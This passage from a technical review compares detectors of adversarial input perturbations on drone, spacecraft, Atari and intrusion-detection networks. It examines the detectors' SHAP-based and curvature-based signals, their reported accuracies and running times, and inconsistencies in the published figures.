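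The hypothesis also suggests that detection is likely to fail when an attack barely changes the output, because the inequality then allows the explanation to stay almost the same. Hickling and colleagues suggest this as a reason one of their drone detectors missed some attacks. Detection may still work even then, because the Shapley values can change in opposite directions and offset each other. For example, a shift from 27.5 and −12.5 to 35 and −20 leaves the yaw rate at 15.

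Attacks with realistic content are harder to detect. A scene with a false ball or a delayed camera image still looks normal, and the policy responds to it as usual, so the explanation can be normal too. An adaptive attacker can also try to change the action while keeping the explanation normal.

SHAP values discard information as well. In an example from Lundberg and Lee, a model scores how sick a person is based on fever and cough. The score is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with only one of the two symptoms, and 2 with both. For a person with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1 (relative to having neither). A model that simply added one point per symptom would give this person the same explanation, but it would score a person with one symptom 1 instead of 5. An attack that changes how inputs interact may therefore barely change their separate SHAP values.

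### SHAP signatures in image classification

Fidel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on two image classifiers. The first, a 56-layer network called ResNet-56, correctly labelled 93.4% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The second, a smaller convolutional network, had 99.3% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

Fidel and colleagues apply DeepSHAP to the units of the network's last hidden layer instead of the input pixels. DeepSHAP estimates how much each unit contributes to each of the ten classes, and they call the resulting list of values a signature. The CIFAR-10 network has 64 units in this layer, so its signatures have 640 values. The MNIST network has 128 units, which give 1,280 values. A small neural network with three hidden layers then classifies each signature as normal or adversarial. Unlike visual foresight or AD3, this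 detector needs examples of attacks for training.

The attacks included FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner, with various settings and measures of perturbation size. Each attack targeted a specific wrong class, and the researchers kept only the successful ones. They trained the CIFAR-10 detector on about 19,500 normal and 10,100 adversarial pictures, and tested it on about 9,300 other normal pictures and 8,000 other adversarial ones. The MNIST sets were larger.

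| Test | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of the kinds used in training | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| Attacks left out of training | 0.965 | 0.973 |

The second row is encouraging because an operator cannot collect examples of every future attack. But the researchers left out only one combination of attack method and distance measure at a time, so the training set could still contain closely related attacks. For example, projected gradient descent (PGD) is a variant of BIM. A stricter test would leave out the whole family of related attacks.

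Hickling and colleagues later summarised the detection rates as 12.6% to 100%, with most above 90%. Fidel and colleagues do not state that range in their text or tables, but it presumably comes from their chart of the individual rates. They report high detection rates for most attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. One very low rate would be compatible with their overall results. If a detector caught 95% of each of 19 kinds of attack and 12.6% of a twentieth, its average would still be about 91%. An operator who expects a particular attack therefore needs the rate for that attack rather than the average.

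The experiments also leave open how much the explanations added. With a fixed background, the 640 values depend entirely on the layer's 64 activations, so they contain no information that the activations lack. They may still make the difference between normal and adversarial inputs easier for a small network to learn. Testing this would require training the same detector on the raw activations, which Fidel and colleagues did not do. They cite an earlier activation-based detector with an average accuracy of 87%, but it was tested against different attacks on different networks. The motorway detector of Pintor and colleagues, which uses activations directly, did very well against strong attacks.

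*DeepSHAP Summary for Adversarial Example Detection*, a 2023 follow-up, computed Shapley values layer by layer on CIFAR-10. Detection became more accurate as the detector received values from more layers. A variant replaces the values with a map that marks only the most important units. The results are preliminary and, like those of Fidel and colleagues, concern single images.

### How far explanations shift under attack

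*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026) measured the shift on sequences. Its two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a similar design called a GRU, read five consecutive network traffic records and label the last as normal or as one of nine kinds of cyberattack. FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.1$, a tenth of a standard deviation for the numerical features, cut accuracy from about 96% to 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU.

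For each input they compared the explanation before and after the perturbation. One measure, drift, is the average absolute change in the SHAP values:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_i |\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')|$$

The second measure is the share of the most important features that appear in both explanations. Most inputs scored between 0 and 0.4, so the perturbation usually replaced more than half of these features. Some of this change may be estimation error, because Kernel SHAP used only 100 samples per explanation. Comparing two explanations of the same clean input would show how much.

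A simple rule flagged an input if the drift was high or the overlap was low. The researchers also trained a logistic regression on six statistics of the shift. The table gives the AUC of each detector.

| Test | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| 100 inputs, simple rule | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 100 inputs, logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 inputs, simple rule | 0.70 | 0.73 |

The larger test used a faster gradient-based approximation, so the lower figures may partly reflect the change of method. Maseno and colleagues consider the larger test more credible and conclude that drift is informative but does not separate the two groups perfectly. In the smaller test, the range of drift for inputs labelled adversarial fell within the range for those labelled normal, so no single threshold on drift could separate them.

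In the test on 100 inputs, "adversarial" meant that the perturbation had changed the network's prediction, and "normal" meant that it had not. The detector was therefore separating successful perturbations from failed ones, not attacked inputs from clean ones. The larger test probably used the same labels, because its reported accuracy, recall and false-positive rate imply that about 37% of the LSTM's inputs and 47% of the GRU's counted as adversarial, which matches how often FGSM changed each network's prediction. Failed perturbations also shift explanations, so telling them apart from successful ones may be harder than recognising clean inputs.

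In another respect the task was easier than real detection, because every drift score requires the clean version of the same input, and a deployed detector receives only one version. The agent's previous observation can partly substitute for the clean version, since consecutive observations are usually similar and so are their explanations. If the depth value in the yaw example was 26 one step earlier and is now −19, the fall of 45 is suspicious even without the clean image. An obstacle that suddenly comes into view could cause a similar jump, so a detector that uses this evidence has to learn how explanations change during normal flight.

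## SHAP-based detectors for drones and spacecraft

Hickling and colleagues built two detectors that use SHAP explanations of a drone's decisions to detect attacks. One of them, LSTM-AD, takes the explanations of ten successive decisions as input, so it could learn how explanations normally change during a flight. Two later detectors from the same university, which protect a simulated Mars lander and a spacecraft's camera system, also use SHAP values and an LSTM but classify each decision separately.

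### The drone and the attack

The drone is a simulated quadcopter that flies between obstacles to one of two goals about 20 metres away. A laser scanner measures the drone's distance to its surroundings, and software turns the measurements into a depth image. The policy's inputs are the five latest depth images and the bearing and distance to the goal. Hickling and colleagues trained the policy with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions such as forward speed and yaw rate.

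They also added an artificial potential field, a hand-written rule that adjusts the policy's action to turn the drone away from nearby obstacles and pull it towards the goal. Without an attack, the drone completed 97% of its test runs with this aid and 80% without it. Under attack, with the aid switched off, it completed 35%, so the harm from the attack should be measured as the fall from 80% to 35%. An attacked drone might do better with the aid on, but these figures cannot show by how much.

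FGSM changed the drone's decisions too little at small perturbation sizes, so the researchers used BIM with 20 iterations and an $\epsilon$ of 1. On a 0-to-1 scale, a change of 1 would wipe out the image, so the figure presumably refers to grey levels from 0 to 255. Their formula adds the full step at every iteration without limiting the total, so a pixel could change by up to 20 levels, or about 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. Because the drone recovered from a single attacked step, each attack in the flight tests lasted five steps, starting at a random moment.

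Hickling and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the guidance decision by at least 33%. Raising $\epsilon$ or the number of iterations increased the success rate until it levelled off at 61.1%. They also placed the drone at five distances from an obstacle and seven bearings to the goal. At 3 metres, the attack changed the yaw rate by 21 to 26 degrees per second. At 1.5 metres, it changed the yaw rate by more than 60 degrees per second at five of the seven bearings and had no effect at the other two. At 1 metre, it had no effect at any bearing, which they attribute to the obstacle filling the depth image.

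These failures matter for detection, because an attack that leaves the yaw rate unchanged may barely change the SHAP values.

### Explaining every pixel

The researchers first tried a fully connected network, the type that Fidel and colleagues had used for image classifiers. It reached only 56% accuracy in a preliminary test, where guessing would give about 50% if half the examples were attacked. One likely reason is that such a network has separate weights for every pixel, so learning to recognise an obstacle's edge in one part of the image does not automatically let it recognise the same edge elsewhere. A convolutional network avoids this problem by applying the same small filters across the whole image.

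CNN-AD is a convolutional network that takes the SHAP values as input in the form of images, with positive and negative values in different colours. It uses only the values for the yaw rate, because the drone flies close to its maximum speed throughout. In a typical image of a column, the pixels on each side of the column favour a turn towards that side. Hickling and colleagues expected explanations of clean inputs to show obstacle edges clearly, and explanations of attacked inputs to give less weight to the edges and more to the pixels the attack had changed.

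The detector applies six convolutional layers to each of the five most recent SHAP pictures, and then five fully connected layers produce a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 counts as an alarm. For training, the researchers took 5,000 states recorded while the policy was learning and created attacked examples with the same BIM settings.

CNN-AD was 99% accurate on its training data, 90% accurate on validation data and 80% accurate in simulated flights. The drop from training to validation suggests that it partly overfitted the training data. The further drop in simulated flights suggests that the recorded states did not fully represent the states in flight, which is a reason to prefer flight tests to held-out recorded data.

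In the flight test, the researchers created a clean and an attacked version of the observation at every step. Half the examples were therefore attacked, and all of these counted as positives, whether or not they changed the drone's decision. The researchers suggest that CNN-AD missed many of the attacks that had little effect. A simple calculation fits this idea. If a detector caught every successful attack, missed all the others and never raised a false alarm, its accuracy would be

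$$\frac{61.1\% + 100\%}{2} \approx 80.6\%$$

This is very close to the measured 80%, but it does not prove the explanation. A detector that missed 20% of all attacks and wrongly flagged 20% of clean observations would also be 80% accurate.

CNN-AD also took many seconds to compute the SHAP values for one decision, which made it impractical in flight.

### Moving to a hidden layer

LSTM-AD uses SHAP values for 48 units inside the policy network instead of for the pixels. These units form a GRU, a recurrent layer at the end of the part that processes the depth images. The policy combines their output with the bearing and the distance to choose an action. Hickling and colleagues split the network after the GRU and apply DeepSHAP only to the second half, which takes the GRU's 48 outputs as input.

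This reduces the computation in two ways. CNN-AD's method produces more than 300,000 SHAP values per decision, one for each combination of 163,840 pixel values and two actions, whereas LSTM-AD needs only 48 for the yaw rate. DeepSHAP also no longer has to pass contributions back through the convolutional layers. LSTM-AD could therefore check every step in flight.

The hidden layer also concentrates the evidence of an attack in fewer values. The depth images can affect the action only through these 48 units, so an attack on the images that changes the action must change the value of at least one unit. In the earlier yaw example, dividing the change in output evenly gives about 0.9 per unit, compared with less than 0.0003 per pixel.

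In return, the detector loses some information:

- It no longer knows where in the image the evidence came from, so it cannot check whether the important pixels follow an obstacle's edges.
- It cannot examine how the first half turned the image into 48 numbers, which is where the attack takes effect. If an attacked image produces the same numbers as a real scene, with the same bearing and distance, the explanation will also be the same.
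- It depends on one particular policy. If an operator retrains the policy from scratch, unit 17 may respond to something quite different, and the detector will need retraining too.

LSTM-AD also discards the SHAP values for the bearing and distance, because the attack changes only the depth images. But these SHAP values can shift too, as the bearing's did in the yaw example. DeepSHAP has already computed them, so including them would add almost no work.

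The researchers reasoned that one set of 48 values contains limited information, so they give the detector ten successive sets. An LSTM layer with 100 units processes the sets in order, and four fully connected layers then produce the detector's output. Each set summarises five depth images, so the ten sets cover 14 images in total if the agent's decisions are consecutive.

States recorded at random would not form realistic sequences, so the researchers made the training data by flying the drone through its training course and generating a clean and an attacked example at every step. They collected 15,000 of each. With enough training, LSTM-AD reached 100% accuracy on this data, but the researchers stopped after 1,200 passes because that gave the best validation result. At that point, its accuracy was 95% on the training data, 91% on the validation data and 90% in testing. The paper's abstract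 gives the 91% validation figure, but the 90% from testing is comparable with CNN-AD's 80%.

If half the test examples were attacked, as in the CNN-AD test, an accuracy of 90% requires a recall of at least 80%. LSTM-AD must then have flagged some attacks that changed the decision by less than 33%. If these made up 39% of the attacks, it caught at least about half of them. These attacks may have shifted the hidden-layer values in ways that cancelled out in the yaw rate, or the detector may have recognised other attacked steps in the same window.

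### Which steps of the window were attacked

Hickling and colleagues do not say which of the ten steps in an attacked window contained a perturbed observation. Their description fits several possibilities, and the 90% figure would mean something different for each.

| Attacked steps | What the detector could learn | Effect on detecting a five-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last | A sudden change after nine normal steps | It could flag the first attacked step, but later windows would contain more attacked steps than in training |
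| All ten | What an attacked explanation looks like, without comparing steps | At most half the window would resemble the training examples |
| Several in a row | Either of these | The training examples would be closest to the real attack |

The researchers say that the detector looks for a change from the previous steps, which suggests the first possibility. But generating an attacked example at every step could also produce windows in which all ten steps are attacked. The LSTM might then combine ten separate pieces of evidence, and we would learn little about temporal coherence from its accuracy.

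The window layout also affects how the evaluator should count alarms. After a five-step attack ends, the next nine windows still contain at least one attacked step, although the newest observation is clean. An alarm in one of these windows is useful to an operator who wants to know about a recent attack, but it is a false positive if the detector is meant to judge whether the current observation is safe to use.

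The drone can act on either the clean or the attacked version of an observation. If it acted on the clean one while the researchers collected their examples, the attack never affected the flights that produced the attacked windows. In a real attack, a wrong turn changes what the drone sees next. This could make the attack easier to detect, because the drone ends up in an unusual position, or harder, because the policy responds normally to that position.

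A ten-step window can also delay the first decision. In the flight that Hickling and colleagues plotted, the drone was already steering around an obstacle by step 8. If the detector needs a full window, it could not have checked the start of that manoeuvre.

The increase in accuracy from 80% to 90% cannot be attributed to the longer sequence, because LSTM-AD also used a different layer, a different type of network and a larger training set made in a different way. CNN-AD also used some history, since its input was five SHAP images. A fairer comparison would be to train a detector on the same 48 values from only one step. If it also reached about 90%, the improvement would have come from something other than the sequence.

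### The Mars lander

*Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC* (Wang and Aouf, 2024) applies the hidden-layer approach to a simulated Mars landing. (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control.) The simulator uses a terrain model of Jezero Crater and accounts for atmospheric drag and the fuel the lander burns. The lander can move in three dimensions but does not rotate.

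The policy receives only the current and previous camera images, each 24 by 24 pixels in colour, and sets the thrust in each direction. Because the ground looks different from different heights, Wang and Aouf trained three policies, for altitudes above 400 metres, from 400 down to 30 metres, and for the final descent. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages the agent to try varied actions during training. A landing counted as successful if the spacecraft touched down within 5 metres of the target at less than 2 metres per second, and all 300 test landings without attacks succeeded.

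The policy network reduces the two images to 16 features before choosing the three thrusts. DeepSHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to each thrust, using 1,000 background states, compared with 30 for CNN-AD. This gives 48 values per decision, the same number as for the drone. The Mars detector reads these values from a single step, 16 for each thrust, whereas LSTM-AD reads 48 values for one action at each of ten steps.

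The detector's LSTM therefore processes the three thrust directions of a single decision as its sequence. Wang and Aouf chose this design because an attack may disturb all three outputs together, and the relationships between them could help reveal it. This is reasonable, but the order of the directions has no temporal meaning, and the detector never receives the explanation of an earlier decision. The only history comes from the previous image in the policy's own input. The results are not evidence for temporal coherence, even though LSTMs are designed for sequences.

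Wang and Aouf generated 30,000 clean examples and 30,000 FGSM examples, 6,000 at each of five perturbation sizes. They trained the detector on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 12,000. It was 97.16% accurate on the test examples and 96.89% on the training examples, so there is no sign that it memorised the training data.

They then tested the detector during 30 landings at each perturbation size. Each attack began at a random step and lasted 30 steps or until touchdown. The values of $\epsilon$ are on the 0-to-1 scale.

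| $\epsilon$ | Successful landings | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 100% | 84.0% |
| 5/255 | 40% | 98.94% |
| 10/255 | 20% | 99.39% |
| 15/255 | 3.33% | 99.76% |
| 20/255 | 0% | 99.64% |

Wang and Aouf report an average detection accuracy of 96.35%, which matches these rows. They also report an average landing success of 48.67%, which would require 73 successful landings out of 150, but the rows add up to only 49, or 32.67%. The mistake is more likely to be in the average than in the rows, because the success rate in the rows falls steadily as the attacks get stronger.

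At the smallest perturbation, 1/255, the detector's recall was probably much lower than its 84.0% accuracy. At 15/255, it misclassified only 0.24% of all frames, so it must rarely have flagged clean ones. If clean frames were much the same in the landings at 1/255, nearly all the errors there, about 16% of all frames, were missed attacks. The detector would then have missed about a third of the attacked frames if half of all frames were attacked, and more than 60% if a quarter were.

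These misses did no visible harm, since all 30 landings succeeded, but 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Perturbations this small might also mislead a different policy. Lin and colleagues changed the actions of Atari agents with a perturbation of 0.003, slightly smaller than the smallest one here, about 0.004. A detector with the same weakness could miss harmful attacks on such a policy.

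### The spacecraft's pose estimator

A year earlier, *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) presented a similar detector for a spacecraft approaching a satellite. The detector protects a pose estimator, a network that estimates the satellite's relative position and orientation from a camera image. This network is not a policy because it does not choose actions. A separate guidance rule uses the estimate to move the spacecraft, so a wrong estimate can still lead to a wrong movement.

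In a simulated approach from 60 metres to 10 metres from a satellite, attacks that began within 30 metres of it and lasted 15 or more consecutive frames usually made the spacecraft miss its target position. But none of the attacks tested at $\epsilon = 0.01$ on the 0-to-1 scale had this effect.

The estimator has nine outputs, three for position and six for orientation. For each output, the detector uses SHAP values for 1,000 units in a hidden layer, giving 9,000 values per image. As in the Mars detector, the LSTM processes these values one output at a time within a single decision. The attacks lasted several frames, but the detector classified each frame separately.

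Wang and colleagues generated 15,000 clean examples and 15,000 attacked with FGSM at five perturbation sizes from 0.01 to 0.5. The largest would be easy to see, since it changes pixels by half the full brightness range. The detector was 99.90% accurate on held-out examples, and they then tested it on three new simulated approaches.

They also tested it on real photographs. They built a one-ninth-scale model of the Jason-1 satellite and used a robot arm to move a camera towards it along three paths, taking 750 images on each. For this test, they retrained the pose estimator and the detector on computer-generated images of the model. They replaced the background of each photograph with black and then added the perturbations digitally.

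| $\epsilon$ | Accuracy on simulated approaches | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 99.98 to 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.96 to 99.98% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.98 to 100% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 96.94 to 99.02% | 90.44% |

The perfect scores on photographs are encouraging. They mean no clean photograph caused a false alarm in those tests, even though the detector had trained only on computer-generated images. But false alarms were fairly easy to avoid, because the photographs showed one object in one laboratory against a black background.

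At $\epsilon = 0.01$, the detector was wrong on almost 10% of the photographs. Each clean frame had a 0.2 probability of starting a ten-frame attack, so attacks should have covered about 70% of the frames. If all the errors were missed attacks, the detector missed about 13% of the attacked frames.

Wang and colleagues report average accuracies of 99.21% in simulation and 96.29% on photographs, but averaging all the rows gives 99.52% and 97.78%. Both reported figures exactly match the average for the three smallest perturbation sizes, so Wang and colleagues probably left out the two largest. Their averages slightly understate the accuracy across all sizes.

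In both space studies, detection was weakest at the smallest perturbation, which was also the least harmful. This fits the idea that an attack that changes the output must also change the explanation. But smaller perturbations may simply leave fewer traces of any kind. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require testing small perturbations that still cause large errors, and neither study included any.

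### Limits common to the three studies

In all three studies, the researchers added the perturbation in software after the camera or scanner had produced its data. This is true even of the rendezvous study, whose photographs of the satellite model make it more realistic than the other two. Physical attacks, such as putting a patterned sticker on a satellite or shining a laser at a scanner, are subject to different constraints. A sticker, for example, has to work from many angles and can cover only part of the image. Hickling and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both leave physical attacks to future work.

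The attacks used in testing also closely resembled those used in training. The drone detectors were trained and tested on BIM, and the space detectors on FGSM at the same five perturbation sizes. Their accuracies therefore measure how well they recognise familiar attacks, but not how they would respond to a Carlini-Wagner attack, a universal perturbation or a delayed image. The lack of tests on universal perturbations is particularly important because these are so quick to apply. Unfamiliar attacks are less of a problem for visual foresight and AD3, which learn what is normal without needing examples of attacks.

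It is also unclear how much the SHAP values contribute, because the researchers, like Fidel and colleagues, did not train the same detector on the hidden-layer activations alone. That detector would be simpler and faster, and it might be equally accurate.

The researchers also did not run detectors such as visual foresight or feature squeezing on the same flights and landings. Hickling and colleagues explain that their results were hard to compare with earlier ones because the applications and measures of success differed, and they call for more standardised measures.

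All three studies come from one research group and share an author, Nabil Aouf. The European Space Agency funded both space studies. The university's account, Research Plus' *Protecting AI guided spacecraft from cyber threats*, describes the spacecraft work as a major step, but it is publicity and adds no independent test.

Other groups have used explanations to defend agents against different threats. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Guo and colleagues for a simulated contest in which an opponent misleads the agent with odd behaviour, such as pretending to fall. They compared explanations of lost and won episodes to find when this behaviour did the most damage, then hid the misleading cues from the agent at those moments. The survey also covers *SHINE*, by Yuan and colleagues, which uses explanations to identify the features that trigger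 a backdoor, a hidden weakness that an attacker plants during training. Both methods support the idea that explanations can help to defend an agent, but neither replicates the drone or spacecraft detectors.

The network-traffic study by Maseno and colleagues is closer, but its AUC of 0.70 to 0.88 is much less impressive than the accuracies from the space studies. Although AUC and accuracy are not directly comparable, and its detectors were much simpler, the result is a reason not to assume that SHAP values will work equally well with another model, another kind of data or another research group's attacks.

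## Accuracy and speed of the detectors compared

Published results for these detectors include 80% accuracy on a simulated drone and perfect precision and recall in *Pong*, but these figures measure different things. A detector that uses neither history nor explanations is a useful baseline, because these signals are only worth the extra computation if they work better than a simple check of the current input.

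### A detector based on curvature

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, proposed a single-step detector for Atari agents. It uses a loss $J$ that is low when the policy is confident in its preferred action. The detector takes a small step $\eta$ away from the observation $s$, in a direction given by the signs of the gradient, and compares the real loss there with a straight-line prediction:

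$$\mathcal{L}(s) = J(s + \eta) - \big[J(s) + \nabla J(s) \cdot \eta\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is zero where the loss follows a straight line and negative where it curves downwards. Suppose the loss at a clean frame is 0.20, the linear prediction after the step is 0.25, and the actual value is 0.21. Then $\mathcal{L}$ is −0.04. At an attacked frame, the predicted and actual values might both be 0.25, so $\mathcal{L}$ is 0. If $\mathcal{L}$ averages −0.04 in clean play with a standard deviation of 0.01, the attacked frame is four standard deviations from the average. The operator sets the threshold from clean play alone.

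The loss should curve downwards less steeply around attacked frames than around clean ones. An attacker searches near one observation for a point where the policy selects a wrong action. If the search ends at a local minimum, the loss cannot curve steeply downwards in any direction there, or the attacker could have lowered it further. Training adjusts the policy's weights over many observations and does not optimise any single observation in this way, so the loss can still curve steeply downwards around clean frames.

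Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested six attacks on seven Atari games and measured recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Averaged over the games, recall was 99.8% for FGSM, 86% for Carlini-Wagner and 80% for Elastic Net, a variant of Carlini-Wagner that alters fewer pixels. The lowest recall for any attack on a single game was 69%. An earlier detector from image classification, which adds random noise and measures how the output changes, caught 62% of FGSM attacks and 4% of Carlini-Wagner attacks on average.

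These results fit the theory only in part. The theory assumes that the attack searches for a minimum, as Carlini-Wagner explicitly does, but the detector did much better against FGSM, which takes a single step. One likely reason is that Carlini-Wagner and Elastic Net look for the smallest change that works, so their frames stay closer to clean ones. An attacker who knew about the detector reduced its recall to between 38% and 85%, depending on the game.

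Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen say they are the first to investigate detecting attacks on deep reinforcement learning, but visual foresight preceded their method by six years. They did not compare the two methods, so their results cannot show whether using history would have helped.

### The detectors side by side

In the table, $\epsilon$ is on the 0-to-1 scale unless stated otherwise. "Attacked data" means attack examples the builder needs before the detector can run.

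| Detector | Signal | Task | Attacks tested | Attacked data | Unit scored | Reported performance | Computing time | History needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual foresight (Lin and colleagues) | Action probabilities for predicted and observed frames | Five Atari games | FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner; $\epsilon$ = 0.003 | None | Frame | Precision-recall curves that compare favourably with three single-frame detectors | Not reported | A few frames and actions |
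| AD3 (Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues) | How often one action follows another | Three Atari games | FGSM and four attacks that reuse one perturbation; $\epsilon$ = 0.01 | For tuning | Episode | Perfect in *Pong*; precision and recall as low as 0.2 in *Breakout* | Not reported | 84 to 600 actions before the first possible alarm |
| CNN-AD (Hickling and colleagues) | SHAP values of pixels | Simulated drone | BIM; 20 steps of 1, presumably grey levels | For training | Frame | 80% accuracy | 13.5 s, or about 21 s | Five depth images |
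| LSTM-AD (Hickling and colleagues) | SHAP values of 48 hidden units | Simulated drone | BIM, as for CNN-AD | For training | Ten-step window | 90% accuracy | 0.076 s | Ten decisions |
| Mars detector (Wang and Aouf) | SHAP values of 16 features for three thrusts | Simulated landing | FGSM; $\epsilon$ = 1/255 to 20/255 | For training | Frame | 84.0 to 99.8% accuracy | Not reported | Only the policy's two images |
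| Curvature (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen) | Curvature of the policy's loss | Seven Atari games | Six gradient-based attacks | None | Frame | 69 to 100% recall at 1% false positives | Not reported in seconds | Only the policy's input |

AD3's settings determine how much history it needs. In *Breakout*, the detector for the DQN agent ignores the first 60 actions, then needs a high score on 24 steps (60%) of a 40-step window. For one *Freeway* agent, it ignores the first 400 actions, then needs a high score on every step of a 200-step window.

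### Why the rows cannot be ranked

The attacks differ in strength. Lin and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 0.003, while the drone attack could change a pixel by up to about 0.08, roughly 26 times as much. Attack strength can affect accuracy more than the choice of detector does. The Mars detector's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 98.9% when $\epsilon$ increased from 1/255 to 5/255, a larger gain than the 10-point difference between CNN-AD and LSTM-AD.

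A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the attacks used to test it. If Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen had tested only FGSM, as Wang and Aouf did, their detector would have looked almost perfect.

Accuracy, recall and precision are also different quantities. On a test set that is half attacked, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}{2}$$

If LSTM-AD's test set was balanced, its 90% accuracy could mean 80% recall with no false alarms, or 100% recall with false alarms on 20% of clean windows. These detectors would be very different to use, especially if attacks are rare. The curvature detector's average result against Elastic Net, 80% recall at 1% false positives, also converts to about 90% accuracy on a balanced set. This doesn't show which detector is better, because the tasks and attacks have little in common.

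Hickling and colleagues mix these measures when they compare their results with earlier work. Their table lists LSTM-AD's 91% validation accuracy beside 70% for a detector on a map-navigation task, but elsewhere they describe the 70% as precision. They also credit the visual foresight detector with a detection rate of over 99%, but Lin and colleagues state neither that rate nor the accuracy range discussed earlier.

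Scoring whole episodes can make a weak detector look strong. Suppose a detector catches only 20% of attacked frames, and its misses are independent. Over a 20-frame attack, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.8^{20} \approx 0.99$$

In practice, misses tend to occur in consecutive frames because neighbouring frames are similar, so the true figure would be lower. False alarms also accumulate over an episode. With a false-positive rate of 1% per frame, most clean episodes of a few hundred frames would contain at least one false alarm. AD3 avoids much of this problem by requiring a high score over many steps, but its per-episode figures cannot be compared with the per-frame figures in the other rows.

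Whether failed attacks count as positives can change a result just as much. Lin and colleagues excluded them, while Hickling and colleagues included them. As calculated earlier, CNN-AD's 80% is what a detector would score if it caught every successful attack, missed every failed one and raised no false alarms. It would score 100% if only successful attacks counted as positives.

Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues ran visual foresight and AD3 on the same *Pong* agent, but they compared how often the agent lost. This measure favours AD3 because its alarms suspend the game, whereas the agent with visual foresight had to keep playing. That agent lost two games in ten under the UAP-O attack at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and three in ten at 0.02. Some of those losses may have come after correct alarms, so the loss rates depend on how each defence responds to an attack as much as on how well it detects one.

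### Running times

Hickling and colleagues timed each part of their system. The table also includes their first attempt, the fully connected network that reached 56% accuracy. Times are in seconds per decision.

| Detector | Policy chooses action | SHAP values | Detector network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.053 | 13.14 | 0.056 | 13.25 |
| CNN-AD | 0.052 | 13.33 | 0.162 | 13.54 |
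| LSTM-AD | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.076 |

LSTM-AD adds 0.020 seconds to each decision, which lowers the rate from about 18 decisions a second with the policy alone to about 13. CNN-AD needs 13.5 seconds per decision, almost all of it to compute the SHAP values.

The paper's text gives a time of 20.8 to 21.1 seconds for the pixel-level SHAP values, but its table gives 13.33 seconds, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both times are far too slow for use in flight. If the policy's speed output is in metres per second, the drone's top speed is 1.5 m/s, and in 13.5 seconds it would cover about 20 metres, which is roughly the distance to the goal.

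Moving the SHAP calculation to the hidden layer cut the number of values per action by a factor of about 3,400 but made the calculation only about 700 times faster. Computing time also depends on how many layers DeepSHAP has to pass through, how many background states it uses and how much fixed work the software does. The Mars detector compares each input with 1,000 background states, so LSTM-AD's 0.019 seconds is not a reliable estimate of its speed. Wang and Aouf call their method efficient in the paper's title but report no running time.

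Counting passes through the policy network gives a rough estimate of how long the Atari detectors take. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues measured 1.3 milliseconds for FGSM, which needs one gradient, on a DQN agent. Their timings imply that the agent itself takes about 0.4 milliseconds to respond. The curvature detector needs one gradient and two policy evaluations, so it should take about 2 milliseconds on similar hardware. Dropout detection with 30 passes should take about 12 milliseconds if the passes run one after another. An Atari agent has about 67 milliseconds between decisions, which is enough for either method.

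AD3 should be faster still. With 18 actions, its table has 324 entries, and updating the counts and computing the divergence takes only a few simple operations per entry. Hickling and colleagues write that their detector, LSTM-AD, is the only one that can claim to work in real time. It is the only one in the comparison with a measured time that supports the claim, but some of the others are probably faster.

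### Computing time and detection delay

A detector can be fast to compute and still slow to raise an alarm, because it may have to wait for more evidence. If it needs $n$ attacked observations, the delay from the first of them is

$$\text{delay} = (n - 1)\,\Delta t + c$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the time between observations and $c$ is the computing time after the last one arrives. AD3 has a tiny $c$ and a very large $n$. CNN-AD is the reverse, since it might detect an attack from the first altered image but would report it more than 13 seconds later.

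For LSTM-AD, the delay depends on how many of the ten steps in its window must look wrong before it raises an alarm. If it runs at its maximum rate, $\Delta t$ and $c$ are both 0.076 seconds. The delay would be 0.076 seconds if the detector needed one attacked step and 0.38 seconds if it needed five. The attacks on the drone lasted five steps, so a detector that needed all five would raise the alarm only after the drone had received the last altered image. At 1.5 metres from an obstacle, the attack changed the yaw rate by more than 60 degrees per second, which would turn the drone about 23 degrees off course in 0.38 seconds. If the detector needed six attacked steps, it would miss every five-step attack.

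The published accuracy does not show which of these cases applies, because Hickling and colleagues scored individual windows and did not report the time from the start of an attack to the first alarm.

A ten-decision window also takes time to fill at the start of a flight, about three quarters of a second at the maximum rate. The drone's training flights averaged only 16 steps, though many presumably ended in early crashes. A detector that waited for ten steps would have left more than half of an average training flight unchecked. A builder could fill the missing steps with blank values if the training data included windows filled the same way.

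AD3 is practically unable to detect a five-step attack. In the earlier example, the agent repeats its last action 90% of the time in normal play and 50% under attack. Five attacked steps in an episode of 400 lower the overall rate to 89.5%, which gives a divergence of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the example's threshold. Even against a continuous attack, AD3 can raise its first alarm in *Breakout* only after 84 actions (5.6 seconds), while the shortest attacked games lasted 112 actions (7.5 seconds).

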